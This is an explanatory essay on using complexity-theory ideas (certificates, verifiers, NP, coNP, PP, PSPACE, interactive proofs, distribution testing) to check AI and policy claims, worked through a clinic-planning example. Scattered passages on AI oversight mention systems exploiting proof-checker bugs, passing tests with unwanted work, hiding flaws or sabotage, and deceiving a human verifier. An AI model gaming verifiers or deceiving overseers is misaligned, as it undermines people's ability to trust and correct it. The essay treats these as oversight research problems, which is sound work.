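# Complexity-class analogies for verifying empirical and policy claims

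## What are a certificate and a verifier?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A basic observation in the field is that some problems, such as Sudoku, are hard to solve but easy to check once somebody supplies an answer. Researchers have borrowed this observation because they want to rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that have more knowledge than their users. They hope a person could check an AI system's claims about medicine, the economy or the effects of a law, even if that person could never have worked them out alone, but such claims do not obviously come with anything to check.

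### A worked example

Suppose someone wants to know whether any subset of the ten numbers 14, 23, 37, 41, 58, 66, 79, 85, 92 and 97 adds up to 235. Each number is either in the subset or out of it, so trying every possibility means testing 2^10, or 1,024, subsets. If a stranger proposes 23, 41, 79 and 92, the person can check the answer by doing three additions (64, 143, 235) and confirming that all four numbers are on the list and none is used twice.

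Each number added to the list doubles the number of subsets to search but lengthens the check by at most one addition. A list of 100 numbers has about 10^30 subsets, while checking one takes at most 99 additions. Computer scientists call this problem Subset Sum. Some methods are faster than brute force, but the best still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for a list of n numbers, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. For 100 numbers, that is about a million billion steps.

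The stranger's four numbers are a *certificate* (also called a "witness" or "proof"), which is evidence supplied with a claim so that someone else can check it. The *verifier* is the fixed procedure of adding the numbers and comparing the total with 235. In general, a verifier reads a claim and its certificate, then accepts or rejects the claim. The stranger is the *prover*, a powerful but untrusted party. The check does not depend on the stranger's honesty or on how the stranger found the numbers.

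A good test needs two properties. *Completeness* means that the prover can always get the verifier to accept a true claim. If some subset adds to 235, the prover can submit it and the verifier will accept. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does. If no subset added to 235, every list the prover could submit would either break the rules or give the wrong total. A test needs both properties because a verifier could be complete by accepting everything, or sound by rejecting everything.

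A rejection carries less information than an acceptance, because a claim can be true even when the evidence offered for it is bad. If the stranger had offered 14, 37, 92 and 97, which add to 240, the verifier would have rejected the claim even though it was true.

### The classes

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a certificate of polynomial length that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can solve the problem without using the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

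Fortnow gives another example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026): find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given the 300 names, a verifier checks 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. This problem, Subset Sum and tens of thousands of others are equivalent in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all.

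*coNP* is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is the reverse of the earlier question, whether it is true that *no* subset adds to 235. A single subset that adds to 235 proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a kind of short certificate for "yes" that works for every list. Some lists are easy (if all the numbers are even, no subset can add to an odd number like 235), but for most lists the only obvious evidence is the record of the whole failed search. Most theorists expect that no general short certificate exists, but they have not proved it.

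*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though it may take a very long time. It contains both NP and coNP, because a computer can try one possible certificate after another in the same memory. It also contains the problem of deciding who wins for many two-player games. The natural certificate that the first player wins would be a complete strategy, with a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten choices at each of twenty turns, the strategy must cover 10^20 lines of play, which is too many for any verifier to read.

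An *interactive proof* replaces the written certificate with a conversation. The verifier questions the prover over several rounds, using random choices so that the prover cannot prepare answers in advance. In the textbook example, a prover tries to convince a colour-blind verifier that two balls differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and the chance of twenty right guesses in a row is about one in a million. Soundness therefore holds with very high probability rather than with certainty. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs cover all of PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is believed to be much larger.

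An *oracle* is a source of answers that the parties can question but not inspect. Theorists use it to model whatever they cannot write out as a program. The important case here is human judgment, since we can ask a person whether a step in an argument is convincing but cannot inspect how they reached their answer. A result *relativises* if it still holds when all parties can question the same oracle, and many results do not. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, as Gasarch recalls in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), so no relativising technique can settle whether P equals NP. Shamir's proof does not relativise, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), and this is one reason some researchers prefer a debate between two provers.

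### Machine-checked mathematics

The idea of a certificate and a verifier fits mathematics best. No mathematician can check every result they rely on, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a bottleneck of trust. Lean, a programming language from 2013, offers a way around it. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The code is the certificate and the kernel is the verifier. Strangers can then build on one another's work because they need to trust only the kernel.

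This arrangement had a large test on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an internal AI model, on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two used a construction from it. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language. Lean is designed to catch such errors, because a proof that depends on a wrong sign does not compile.

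A certificate can be long by everyday standards. Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines. The mathematician whom the company asked to look at it ran out of memory trying to compile the code, and he made no statement about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Even so, he only had to run a program, not follow 13 million lines of argument himself.

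The verifier also has to be sound, and this became a concern in 2026. AI models had become very good at finding software bugs, and researchers found several in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing a valid proof, though he has not seen one do so unless asked. He responded with a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used his checker on it. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one, so users can check the same proof with all of them. A false theorem would get through only if every kernel had a bug.

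### What the checker does not check

All this effort ensures that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena gives the example of a one-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a^n + b^n does not equal c^n. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

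That mistake would come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended theorem, or irrelevant to it, is more troublesome because its proof will pass. Of 290 theorems in the OpenAI release that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI supplied some code with each of these papers and never claimed that it stated the main result, but a hasty reader could take it for a certificate of that result.

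*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) raises a subtler version of the complaint about OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It argues that in places the Lean code imposes stronger conditions than the written paper and so proves a weaker result. The Lean theorems are still proved. The objection is that they do not certify the written argument line by line, though a reader of the written paper may suppose that they do.

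The obvious remedy is to read the formal statement, which an expert can often, but not always, do quickly. The classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, now has a Lean proof whose statement rests on around 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Xena's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. *LeanFlow*, a July 2026 paper on turning mathematical texts into Lean, notes that no automated guarantee of faithfulness was available and left this check to experts. Software can make the experts' work easier. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each hypothesis of a Lean theorem to the assumption it is supposed to express in the source paper, and marks hypotheses that the paper never states, so that the paper's author can confirm the meaning without reading the proof.

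The same gap exists for every claim about society, and there it is usually wider. Suppose a mayor says that new bus lanes have made commuters better off. Before anyone can check this, somebody must turn it into an exact statement about particular commuters, their travel times, a period and a comparison. Even if a statistician fully verifies that statement, the mayor's opponents can reasonably reply that it leaves out the shopkeepers, or that minutes saved are a poor measure of being better off. Mathematicians can mostly settle such a dispute by consulting shared definitions, but the mayor and the opponents may not have any.

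### Where the theory stands

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026. Fortnow believes that P does not equal NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by a person or a machine. In November 2026, Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP does not equal VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP that concerns formulas built from addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not settle P versus NP, because algebraic computation may be much weaker than computation in general.

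The Exponential Time Hypothesis, by contrast, is false. 3-SAT is the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula whose clauses contain three variables each. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis that every method of solving it needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, with a Lean proof, for which the exponent in the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Many other hardness results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support, though they may still be true. The figure of 2^(n/2) for Subset Sum in the worked example stands, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT multiplies the variables so much that the new method gives no advantage.

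The analogy does not depend on the unsettled question of whether P equals NP. The three additions show that 23, 41, 79 and 92 make 235 either way, so completeness and soundness hold too. The outcome could affect only how useful the prover is, because nobody would need a prover if finding an answer were as easy as checking one.

Even on that point, the formal question is a poor guide. A method that takes n^100 steps counts as polynomial, but on a list of ten numbers it would take 10^100 steps, while brute force would check only 1,024 subsets. P could therefore equal NP through a method too slow for anyone to use. P could also differ from NP while existing software copes well with the cases people care about, since the inequality means only that no polynomial-time method solves *every* case. Fortnow makes both points. He also predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland*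 (2026), that no version of the new 3-SAT method will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

For the analogy to work in practice, checking the claims at hand must take much less effort than finding out the answer, for the person who has to rely on them. Mathematics has such a gap. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved from 1859 to 2026, whereas *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Breitner's checker gets through the whole of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds. Whether checking is easier in general is a separate question, and one cannot assume that it is easier for claims about society.

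### Who applies the picture to claims about society

Two groups have reason to apply the idea of certificates and verifiers beyond mathematics. The first is people who train AI systems. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training rewards good answers and so requires a way to tell which answers are good. On this view, anyone who wants AI to become good at medicine or economics must first find a way to check answers in those fields. Wei's conditions for a verifiable task include that everyone agrees on what a good solution is and that checking one takes seconds. One of his examples fails the second condition. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but verifying that it benefits the general population would take years.

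The second group, researchers in AI safety, borrows the formal apparatus as well as the intuition. They want to know how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. They treat the system as the prover and a person as the verifier, and look for tests that are sound even if the system is trying to deceive. Since they cannot write a person as a program, they model human judgment as an oracle. Their theorems can therefore cover any question that people can judge, including policy questions, without anyone first showing that the question has a certificate.

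## Is it always easier to check a claim than to establish it?

Checking a claim is not always easier than establishing it, and much depends on the claim's logical form. Someone who claims that a thing exists can show it by producing an example, but no single example can show that no such thing exists, or that a plan works in most cases or in all circumstances. Claims of all these forms come up when a city plans its clinics.

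### Four claims about clinics

Suppose a city has 50,000 households and 60 buildings that could house a clinic. The council has a table of travel times from every household to every building, and everyone accepts its 3 million entries. The council wants every household to be within 15 minutes of a clinic, and it has hired a planner it does not fully trust.

The planner first claims, "These 12 clinic sites put every household within 15 minutes." There are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 12 buildings out of 60, so the council would struggle to find the sites by trial and error. Given the list, a computer can look up the 12 travel times for each household and confirm that at least one is short enough. That takes at most 600,000 lookups, or 50,000 if the planner also names a site for each household. The general problem of deciding whether a given number of sites can cover every household in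 a travel-time table is in NP, and the list of sites is the certificate.

Clinics are expensive, so the council asks whether fewer would be enough. The planner answers that no set of 11 sites would cover every household. This is a coNP claim, since a single set of 11 that did cover every household would refute it. To confirm it directly, the council would have to go through 343 billion sets of 11 buildings and, for each set, find a household it leaves out.

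The planner may have a much shorter proof. Suppose there are 12 households such that no building is within 15 minutes of more than one of them. Each household then needs its own clinic, so 11 clinics cannot be enough. The council can check this condition for all 60 buildings with 720 lookups, 12 per building, far fewer than the check on the first claim needs.

Not every city contains 12 such households, even when it needs 12 clinics. Here are the travel times in a neighbourhood with three households and three buildings:

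| | Building 1 | Building 2 | Building 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household A | 10 min | 22 min | 13 min |
| Household B | 12 min | 9 min | 27 min |
| Household C | 25 min | 14 min | 11 min |

Any two of these households can share a building, but no building is close enough to all three, so the neighbourhood needs two clinics. A city of six such neighbourhoods, far apart, needs 12 clinics, yet the largest group of households no two of which can share has only six members. The claim "no 11 sites would do" is therefore true there, but the planner cannot prove it by naming 12 such households, so the test, though sound, is not complete.

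A more flexible certificate gives each household a weight, chosen so that the households within reach of any one building have a total weight of at most 1. Each clinic then accounts for a weight of at most 1, so the city needs at least as many clinics as the total weight of all its households. (Naming 12 households amounts to giving each of them a weight of 1 and every other household 0.) In the neighbourhood above, each household can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1.5, so one clinic is too few. Over six neighbourhoods the total is 9, which rules out 8 clinics but not 9, 10 or 11. The planner could still finish the proof by noting that the neighbourhoods share no buildings and that each needs two clinics. That argument is also short, but it depends on this city's layout. If one kind of short proof worked for every table, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists do not expect.

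A council can get around this if it accepts a weaker form of soundness. The planner searches all 343 billion sets and hands over a short certificate that the search ran correctly and found nothing. Silvio Micali showed in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that such certificates make verifying easier than deciding for all theorems, given a new complexity assumption or a random oracle (a public source of random answers that everyone can consult). Certificates for false claims may exist, but a prover with realistic computing power cannot find them. The method needs a search that somebody can write as an exact program, which is possible here because the council has a table.

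### Most cases, and whatever happens

The planner's third claim is "The plan works under most combinations of road closures." Suppose 30 roads could flood, and the city's engineers have a program that recalculates travel times for any set of closed roads. Each road is either open or closed, so there are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. Finding one combination under which the plan works, or one under which it fails, does almost nothing to settle whether it works under most of them. The obvious certificate is a list of more than 536 million combinations under which the plan works.

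This is a counting claim, and it belongs to *PP* ("probabilistic polynomial time"), the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all possible cases pass a quick test. PP contains both NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (1998), Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk found that deciding whether a given plan succeeds with at least a stated probability is among the hardest problems in PP, if the description of the possible circumstances is compact. Deciding whether there is a short plan with at least that probability of success belongs to NP with an oracle for PP, which is probably a larger class. The prover can supply the plan as a certificate, but the verifier has to solve a counting problem to check it.

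Random sampling avoids much of the difficulty. The council draws combinations at random, runs the engineers' program on each and counts how often the plan works. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share in a sample of n draws differs from the true share by more than a margin e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). For a margin of five percentage points and a 1% chance of error, 1,060 draws are enough. If the plan works in more than 55% of them, the council can be confident that it works in more than half of all combinations. The number of draws depends on the margin and the chance of error but not on the number of combinations, so 1,060 would also be enough for a city with 300 such roads.

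The council does not need the planner for this check, and it must not let the planner choose the combinations. It also has to accept a slightly different claim, that the plan works in comfortably more than half of the combinations, which is probably what it wanted to know. Sampling can establish this, but if the plan worked in just one combination more than half, the council would need about 10^18 draws to notice, roughly a billion times the number of combinations. The council would also want to draw each combination in proportion to how often real floods produce it, which requires a model of floods because they tend to close neighbouring roads together.

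Sampling is much weaker evidence that a plan *always* works. If the plan failed in 1,000 of the 1.07 billion combinations, a sample of 1,060 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a failure.

The last claim is "Whatever happens, the city can respond in time." Suppose a storm closes six of the 30 roads one after another, and the city may move a mobile clinic after each closure. The claim then means that for every first closure the city has a move such that, for every second closure, it has another move, and so on through the sixth. This is a two-player game, and deciding who wins such games in general is a PSPACE problem. If the city learned of all six closures at once, it would need a plan for each of 593,775 sets of roads. Because it has to act before it knows the next closure, a complete strategy has to cover 427,518,000 sequences of closures.

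The problem is no easier in general when chance events such as storms replace a hostile opponent. In "Games against Nature" (1985), Christos Papadimitriou studied games in which the second player moves at random and the question is whether the first has a strategy that wins more than half the time. He proved that this problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, just as it is against a hostile opponent. One of his examples is a traveller crossing a network whose links may fail along the way.

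The council can make the claim easier to check by asking the city to commit to a rule, such as always sending the mobile clinic to the largest group of households that the closures have cut off. "This rule always works" is only a coNP claim, because a single storm in which the rule fails refutes it. The council can also test the rule on simulated storms. If the rule works in 300 random storms in a row, the council can be fairly sure that it fails in fewer than 1% of storms, since a rule that failed more often would pass this test less than 5% of the time. However, these checks cover only one rule. If it fails, the original claim may still be true, because a different response could have worked.

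### The halting example

People who hope to delegate work to AI systems often rely on the claim that verification is easier than generation. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth disputed this in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, which commenters debated at length.

Wentworth claims that people get the intuition that verification is easier than generation from P versus NP. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so he concludes that P versus NP can only support the intuition *among problems for which verification is easy*. As an example where verification is harder, he points out that generating a computer program that eventually halts is trivial, while verifying that a given program halts is uncomputable.

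The word "uncomputable" refers to the theorem that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts or runs forever. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to other properties of programs, as the Cambridge research centre CSER explains in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. But Wentworth's generator needs to produce only one program, which can be an easy one.

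Several commenters thought that this made the comparison unfair. One complained that "generate" had changed its meaning, from finding a solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution. Another objected that the generator had offered no proof that the program halts. Such a proof would make the verifier's work easier. The newsletter Computer Things describes a suitable certificate, a statement that the program halts within N steps, which the verifier can check by running the program for that long. N may be astronomically large, but it is small for the programs that people find trivial to write. A third commenter observed that many of those programs contain no loops or recursive calls, which is enough for a verifier to see that they halt.

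Another comment proposed a better example, semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. A person can generate one by multiplying two primes, but someone who has only a large number must factor it to verify that it is a semiprime, which is very hard. If the generator also hands over the two primes, the verifier only has to multiply them. Whoever makes an object this way gets the certificate as a by-product. A certificate for a claim about society is harder to get. The planner has to study the table to find the 12 households, if they exist, because the planner did not build the city so that no 11 sites would do.

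### Sand piles and adversaries

Most of the argument was between an optimist, who defended the everyday version of the slogan, and someone who defended the post. The optimist thought the intuition came mostly from ordinary experience rather than complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit.

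The optimist compared the halting example to making a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a 12-inch pile. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and a philosophical discussion of what "tall" means, but the person who ordered the pile can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can ask for a different program.

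This is good advice for someone who needs only one of many acceptable options. If the planner's 12 sites put some households at 14 minutes and 59 seconds, the council can ask for a plan with more room for error. The advice is less useful for claims of fact. If the planner claims that no 11 sites would do, the council cannot ask for a clearer fact about the same city. It can refuse to believe the claim until it sees a short proof, but in a city made up of the awkward neighbourhoods described above, it might then keep looking for an 11-site plan that does not exist.

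The sceptic, who was defending the post, replied that borderline cases were only part of the problem. A verifier has to work for every possible input, and the inputs may be chosen by an adversary looking for cases that fool both the verifier and the person who would otherwise have sent unclear cases back. The sceptic argued that the everyday examples look easy because nobody expects reviewers or fraud investigators to catch everything, and that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review a paper if missing a problem in it carried a death sentence.

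The optimist answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching bad work. How well this answer holds depends on the stakes. A fair chance of being caught can deter a contractor who expects to bid again, but it helps much less when a single undetected failure would be a disaster or when the party being inspected cannot be deterred.

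The adversary need not be malicious. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper on AI systems that write code, argues that every verifier is only a proxy for what people want, and that training widens the gap between the two. A system rewarded for passing a test will tend to produce whatever passes, including work nobody wanted. The paper concludes that verifying solutions has become the harder problem for coding agents.

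### Confirming a flaw and ruling flaws out

The optimist then applied the slogan a second time. It is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, because a defender must examine all of it while an attacker can hide the flaw in one place. But if someone correctly points out the flaw, it is usually easy to confirm, so people can use AI systems to find flaws in other AI systems' work. The optimist asked for a counterexample, a real vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

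Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, relies on the same idea. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he imagines a language model that has written a code base with many subtle bugs. A person will not find them all, but can much more easily judge whether something is a bug once a second model has pointed it out. He applies this to research in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, arguing that people could hand most alignment work to AI systems and concentrate on evaluating it, which he expects to be much easier than doing it.

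The sceptic doubted that the absence of counterexamples meant much, since people would mostly fail to notice arguments they could not follow. The sceptic cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence, because it suggests that jurors cannot always confirm a flaw that one lawyer exposes in another's case. A third participant pointed out that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions or a decision to ignore them.

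The optimist replied that researchers can look for flaws that take an hour to confirm, then ten hours, then a hundred, in settings where the truth eventually comes out. Someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking into the system, even if nobody understands the explanation. The optimist had also looked at entries in a contest for writing innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and thought that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody showed them. This is encouraging evidence about software but weaker evidence about policy, where a critic of an economic forecast usually has no comparable way to prove a flaw. Wentworth has continued to disagree, using a refrigerator as his example in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post about the views of the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

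Another commenter objected that when an AI system keeps reporting problems in code and people keep fixing them, each report is easy to confirm, but people still don't know that the code does exactly what they want. The claim that the code has a flaw is like an NP claim, with the flaw as its certificate, while the claim that it has no flaws is like a coNP claim. One participant made the same distinction about plans. Even if a plan hides no secret message, showing it to people does not make that easy to verify, and whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world is closer to a PSPACE question.

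Programmers have long known this from testing. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. Luu rejects the conclusion that this makes informal reasoning more important than testing.

I would be wrong to treat a failed search for flaws as worthless, however.

 

Suppose the council thinks there is a 50% chance that a plan has a serious flaw, and that a searcher would find such a flaw nine times out of ten. If the searcher finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%. That figure depends on how able and willing the searcher is to find and report flaws. If the searcher would never report a flaw, their silence is no evidence that the plan is sound, and some flaws may be beyond any searcher. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues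 expect automated safety research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. They give two reasons: much of the work has no clear criteria, and human judgment of it is systematically flawed.

A better remedy, when possible, is to find a positive fact that implies the absence of flaws. The 12 households do this for the clinics, and Breitner's proof does it for his proof checker. Engineers also design things so that the question does not arise. One commenter gave the example of websites that replace raw HTML, in which harmful code is hard to rule out, with a simpler format in which users can do little harm.

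### If any valid proof system is allowed

One comment defended the slogan on formal grounds. P and NP are classes of decision problems, and a decision problem does not come with a fixed way of proving its answers. Suppose a method A finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. A verifier can ignore the proof supplied and run A, which is a sound and complete test that takes no more computation than generating did. If people may choose any valid proof system, verifying is therefore never harder than generating.

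The argument is correct, and the commenter called this part trivial because it only restates the fact that every problem in P is also in NP. The substantial claim is that, for some problems, verification is feasible in at least one proof system but generation is infeasible in all of them. The halting example does not contradict this, because the generator there picks the program and never has to decide whether someone else's program halts.

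The guarantee is of little use to a council that relies on an outside planner. It lets the council check the planner's answer by redoing the planner's work, which requires the planner's method, the computing power to run it and a reason to trust it. If the planner is an AI system whose knowledge nobody can write down as a program, the council has no method to run.

### A single claim has no complexity class

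A more basic objection to sorting claims this way is that complexity classes describe infinite families of problems and how the work grows as the problems get larger. The council has only one city and one table. Whether 11 sites would do in that city has a fixed answer, and a program that prints the right answer without reading the table solves the problem in one step. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post pointed out that, for any single program, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts, although we may not know which. Strictly speaking, then, "no 11 sites would do" is one instance of a general problem in coNP, not a coNP claim itself.

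A problem that is hard in general can be easy in a particular instance. Scott Aaronson notes in *Is the P vs. NP problem ill-posed?* that P versus NP is a separate question from whether the hardest problems in NP can be solved efficiently on average. The theorist Ken Regan (2020) writes in *our thoughts on pnp* that most instances of these problems are easy. Good software might well settle the clinic question for a real city in an afternoon.

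The objection is right about what the theorems prove, but the form of a claim still helps people see what evidence to ask for and how a single counterexample would affect the claim. To learn whether a check is practical, they have to count what it requires, such as the number of samples, the number of questions for a judge (a person acting as the verifier) and the hours these take.

Suppose the council has no table, and a local official has to judge whether each household could really make each trip in 15 minutes. Say that the official needs two minutes for a trip, half an hour to judge the plan under one combination of closures, and an hour to judge how a rule copes with one storm. The checks described above would then take this long:

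| Claim | Class of the general problem | What the official judges | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 12 sites reach every household | NP | 50,000 trips, one per household | 1,667 |
| No 11 sites would do | coNP | 720 trips, for 12 households and 60 buildings | 24 |
| The plan works under most closures | PP | 1,060 random combinations | 530 |
| The city's rule copes with at least 99% of storms | PP (for a fixed rule) | 300 random storms | 300 |

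The NP claim has the simplest certificate but takes the most work to check, and the coNP claim takes the least. Different assumptions about the official's time would change the order again.

The effort of checking a claim also depends on what people prepare in advance. Wei points out that some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take as long to check as to do, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He adds that preparation can change the ratio. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases saves a programmer from reading the code. Similarly, the council's table of travel times takes a lot of work to compile, but a computer can then check any number of proposed plans against it in moments.

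If the table would take too long, the council can settle for a weaker claim. If the official checks 300 households chosen at random and finds that all of them can reach their clinic in time, the council can be fairly confident that the plan serves at least 99% of households. This takes ten hours instead of 1,667, but as many as 500 households could still be unable to reach their clinic in time.

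## Can a claim about data be checked with less data than it took to establish?

The council that was planning clinics had a complete table of travel times, and its computer could look up any entry. In the definition of NP, the verifier likewise reads the whole input along with the certificate. Claims about society rarely come with complete data. Someone who doubts that an illness is concentrated in a few places cannot read a file on every resident, but may be able to examine a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

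Random sampling was enough to answer the council's question about road closures without the planner's help, because the question was about a single percentage. Other questions about a population involve thousands or millions of categories. A modest sample reveals little about those unless someone with more data helps, and the verifier may have no reason to trust that person.

### A prover with data and a verifier with a few samples

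*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2018) began the study of how much a prover can help a verifier check a claim about a distribution, meaning the share of a population that falls in each category. The prover knows the whole distribution. The verifier can draw members of the population at random and see which category each belongs to. The prover makes a claim about the distribution and may send evidence or answer questions, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The main measure of efficiency is the number of samples the verifier needs, because its samples are limited.

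Suppose a country is divided into a million blocks of 60 residents each, and a health agency keeps a register of every case of some illness. Each block is a category, so the number of categories, k, is 1,000,000. A newspaper that does not trust the agency can draw cases at random from the register and see which block each one occurred in. The agency might claim that the cases are spread evenly over the blocks, or that they are not.

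Sampling cannot distinguish a perfectly even spread from one that is off by a single case, so the theory measures how wrong a claim is. It uses *total variation distance*, which here is the share of cases that would have to move to another block to make the spread match the claim. If all the cases are spread evenly over only half of the blocks, the distance from an even spread is 0.5. The verifier must accept a true claim with a probability of at least 2/3. If the distribution is further than some chosen distance from anything that fits the claim, the verifier must reject with a probability of at least 2/3, whatever the prover does. If the claim is false but the distribution is within that distance, either verdict is allowed. Repeating the test makes both kinds of error as rare as the verifier likes.

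Some claims have a certificate much like those in NP. Suppose the agency claims that all the cases fall in at most half of the blocks. It hands over a list of 500,000 blocks, and the newspaper draws cases and rejects the claim if any comes from a block not on the list. If every list of that length would miss at least 5% of the cases, each draw has at least a 5% chance of exposing the claim, and 59 draws expose it about 95% of the time. Without the list, the newspaper would need tens of thousands of draws.

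The list is long, and no very short message could replace it. Chiesa and Gur prove that when the proof is a single message, its length in bits times the number of samples the verifier takes cannot be much smaller than the number of samples the verifier would need alone. A proof of p bits can take only 2^p forms. A verifier with no prover could therefore take about p times as many samples, enough to make errors rarer than one in 2^p, and try every possible proof on those same samples. If a short proof and a small sample were enough, this unaided test would contradict the minimum number of samples that any unaided test needs.

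Checking a claim through a conversation can take less data than checking it from a single message, but how much less depends on the claim. The figures below are orders of magnitude, without constant factors, and those in brackets are for a million categories.

| What the newspaper wants to establish | Samples without a prover | Samples with a prover |
|---|---|---|
| The spread is even, as opposed to far from even | √k (1,000) | √k (1,000) |
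| How far the spread is from even, within a margin | k/log k (72,000) | √k (1,000) |
| The spread is far from even, as opposed to close to even | k/log k (72,000) | a constant, whatever k is |

### Proving that the spread is uneven

The constant in the last row is recent. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, describe a one-round protocol that resembles the test with the colour-blind verifier and the two balls. For the newspaper and the agency it goes as follows:

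1. The newspaper tosses a coin in secret.
2. If the coin lands heads, the newspaper draws a real case from the register and notes its block. If it lands tails, the newspaper ignores the register and picks one of the million blocks at random.
3. The newspaper sends the agency the number of the block, without revealing where it came from.
4. The agency guesses whether the block came from a real case.
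5. The newspaper accepts if the guess is right.

If the spread is perfectly even, a block drawn from a real case and a block picked at random have the same distribution, so the agency can only guess. It is right half the time, however much data or computing power it has. If all the cases fall in half of the blocks, the agency can answer "real case" whenever the block is in the affected half. It is then right for every real case and for half of the random blocks, or 75% of the time overall.

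Let S be the set of blocks for which the agency would answer "real case". The agency's chance of being right is 1/2 plus half the difference between the share of cases in S and the share of blocks in S. An honest agency maximizes this difference by choosing the blocks that have more than their even share of cases. The difference then equals d, the distance from an even spread, so the agency's chance of being right is (1 + d)/2. A dishonest agency can choose another set, or choose at random among several, but it cannot do better.

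One round gives little evidence, so the newspaper runs many. Suppose it wants to accept the claim if the distance is at least 0.5 and reject it if the distance is at most 0.1. An honest agency is right at least 75% of the time if the distance is at least 0.5, and no agency can be right more than 55% of the time if it is at most 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, 231 rounds with a pass mark of 65% keep the chance of each kind of error below 1%. The newspaper looks at a real case only when the coin lands heads, so it needs about 115 cases, however many blocks the country has.

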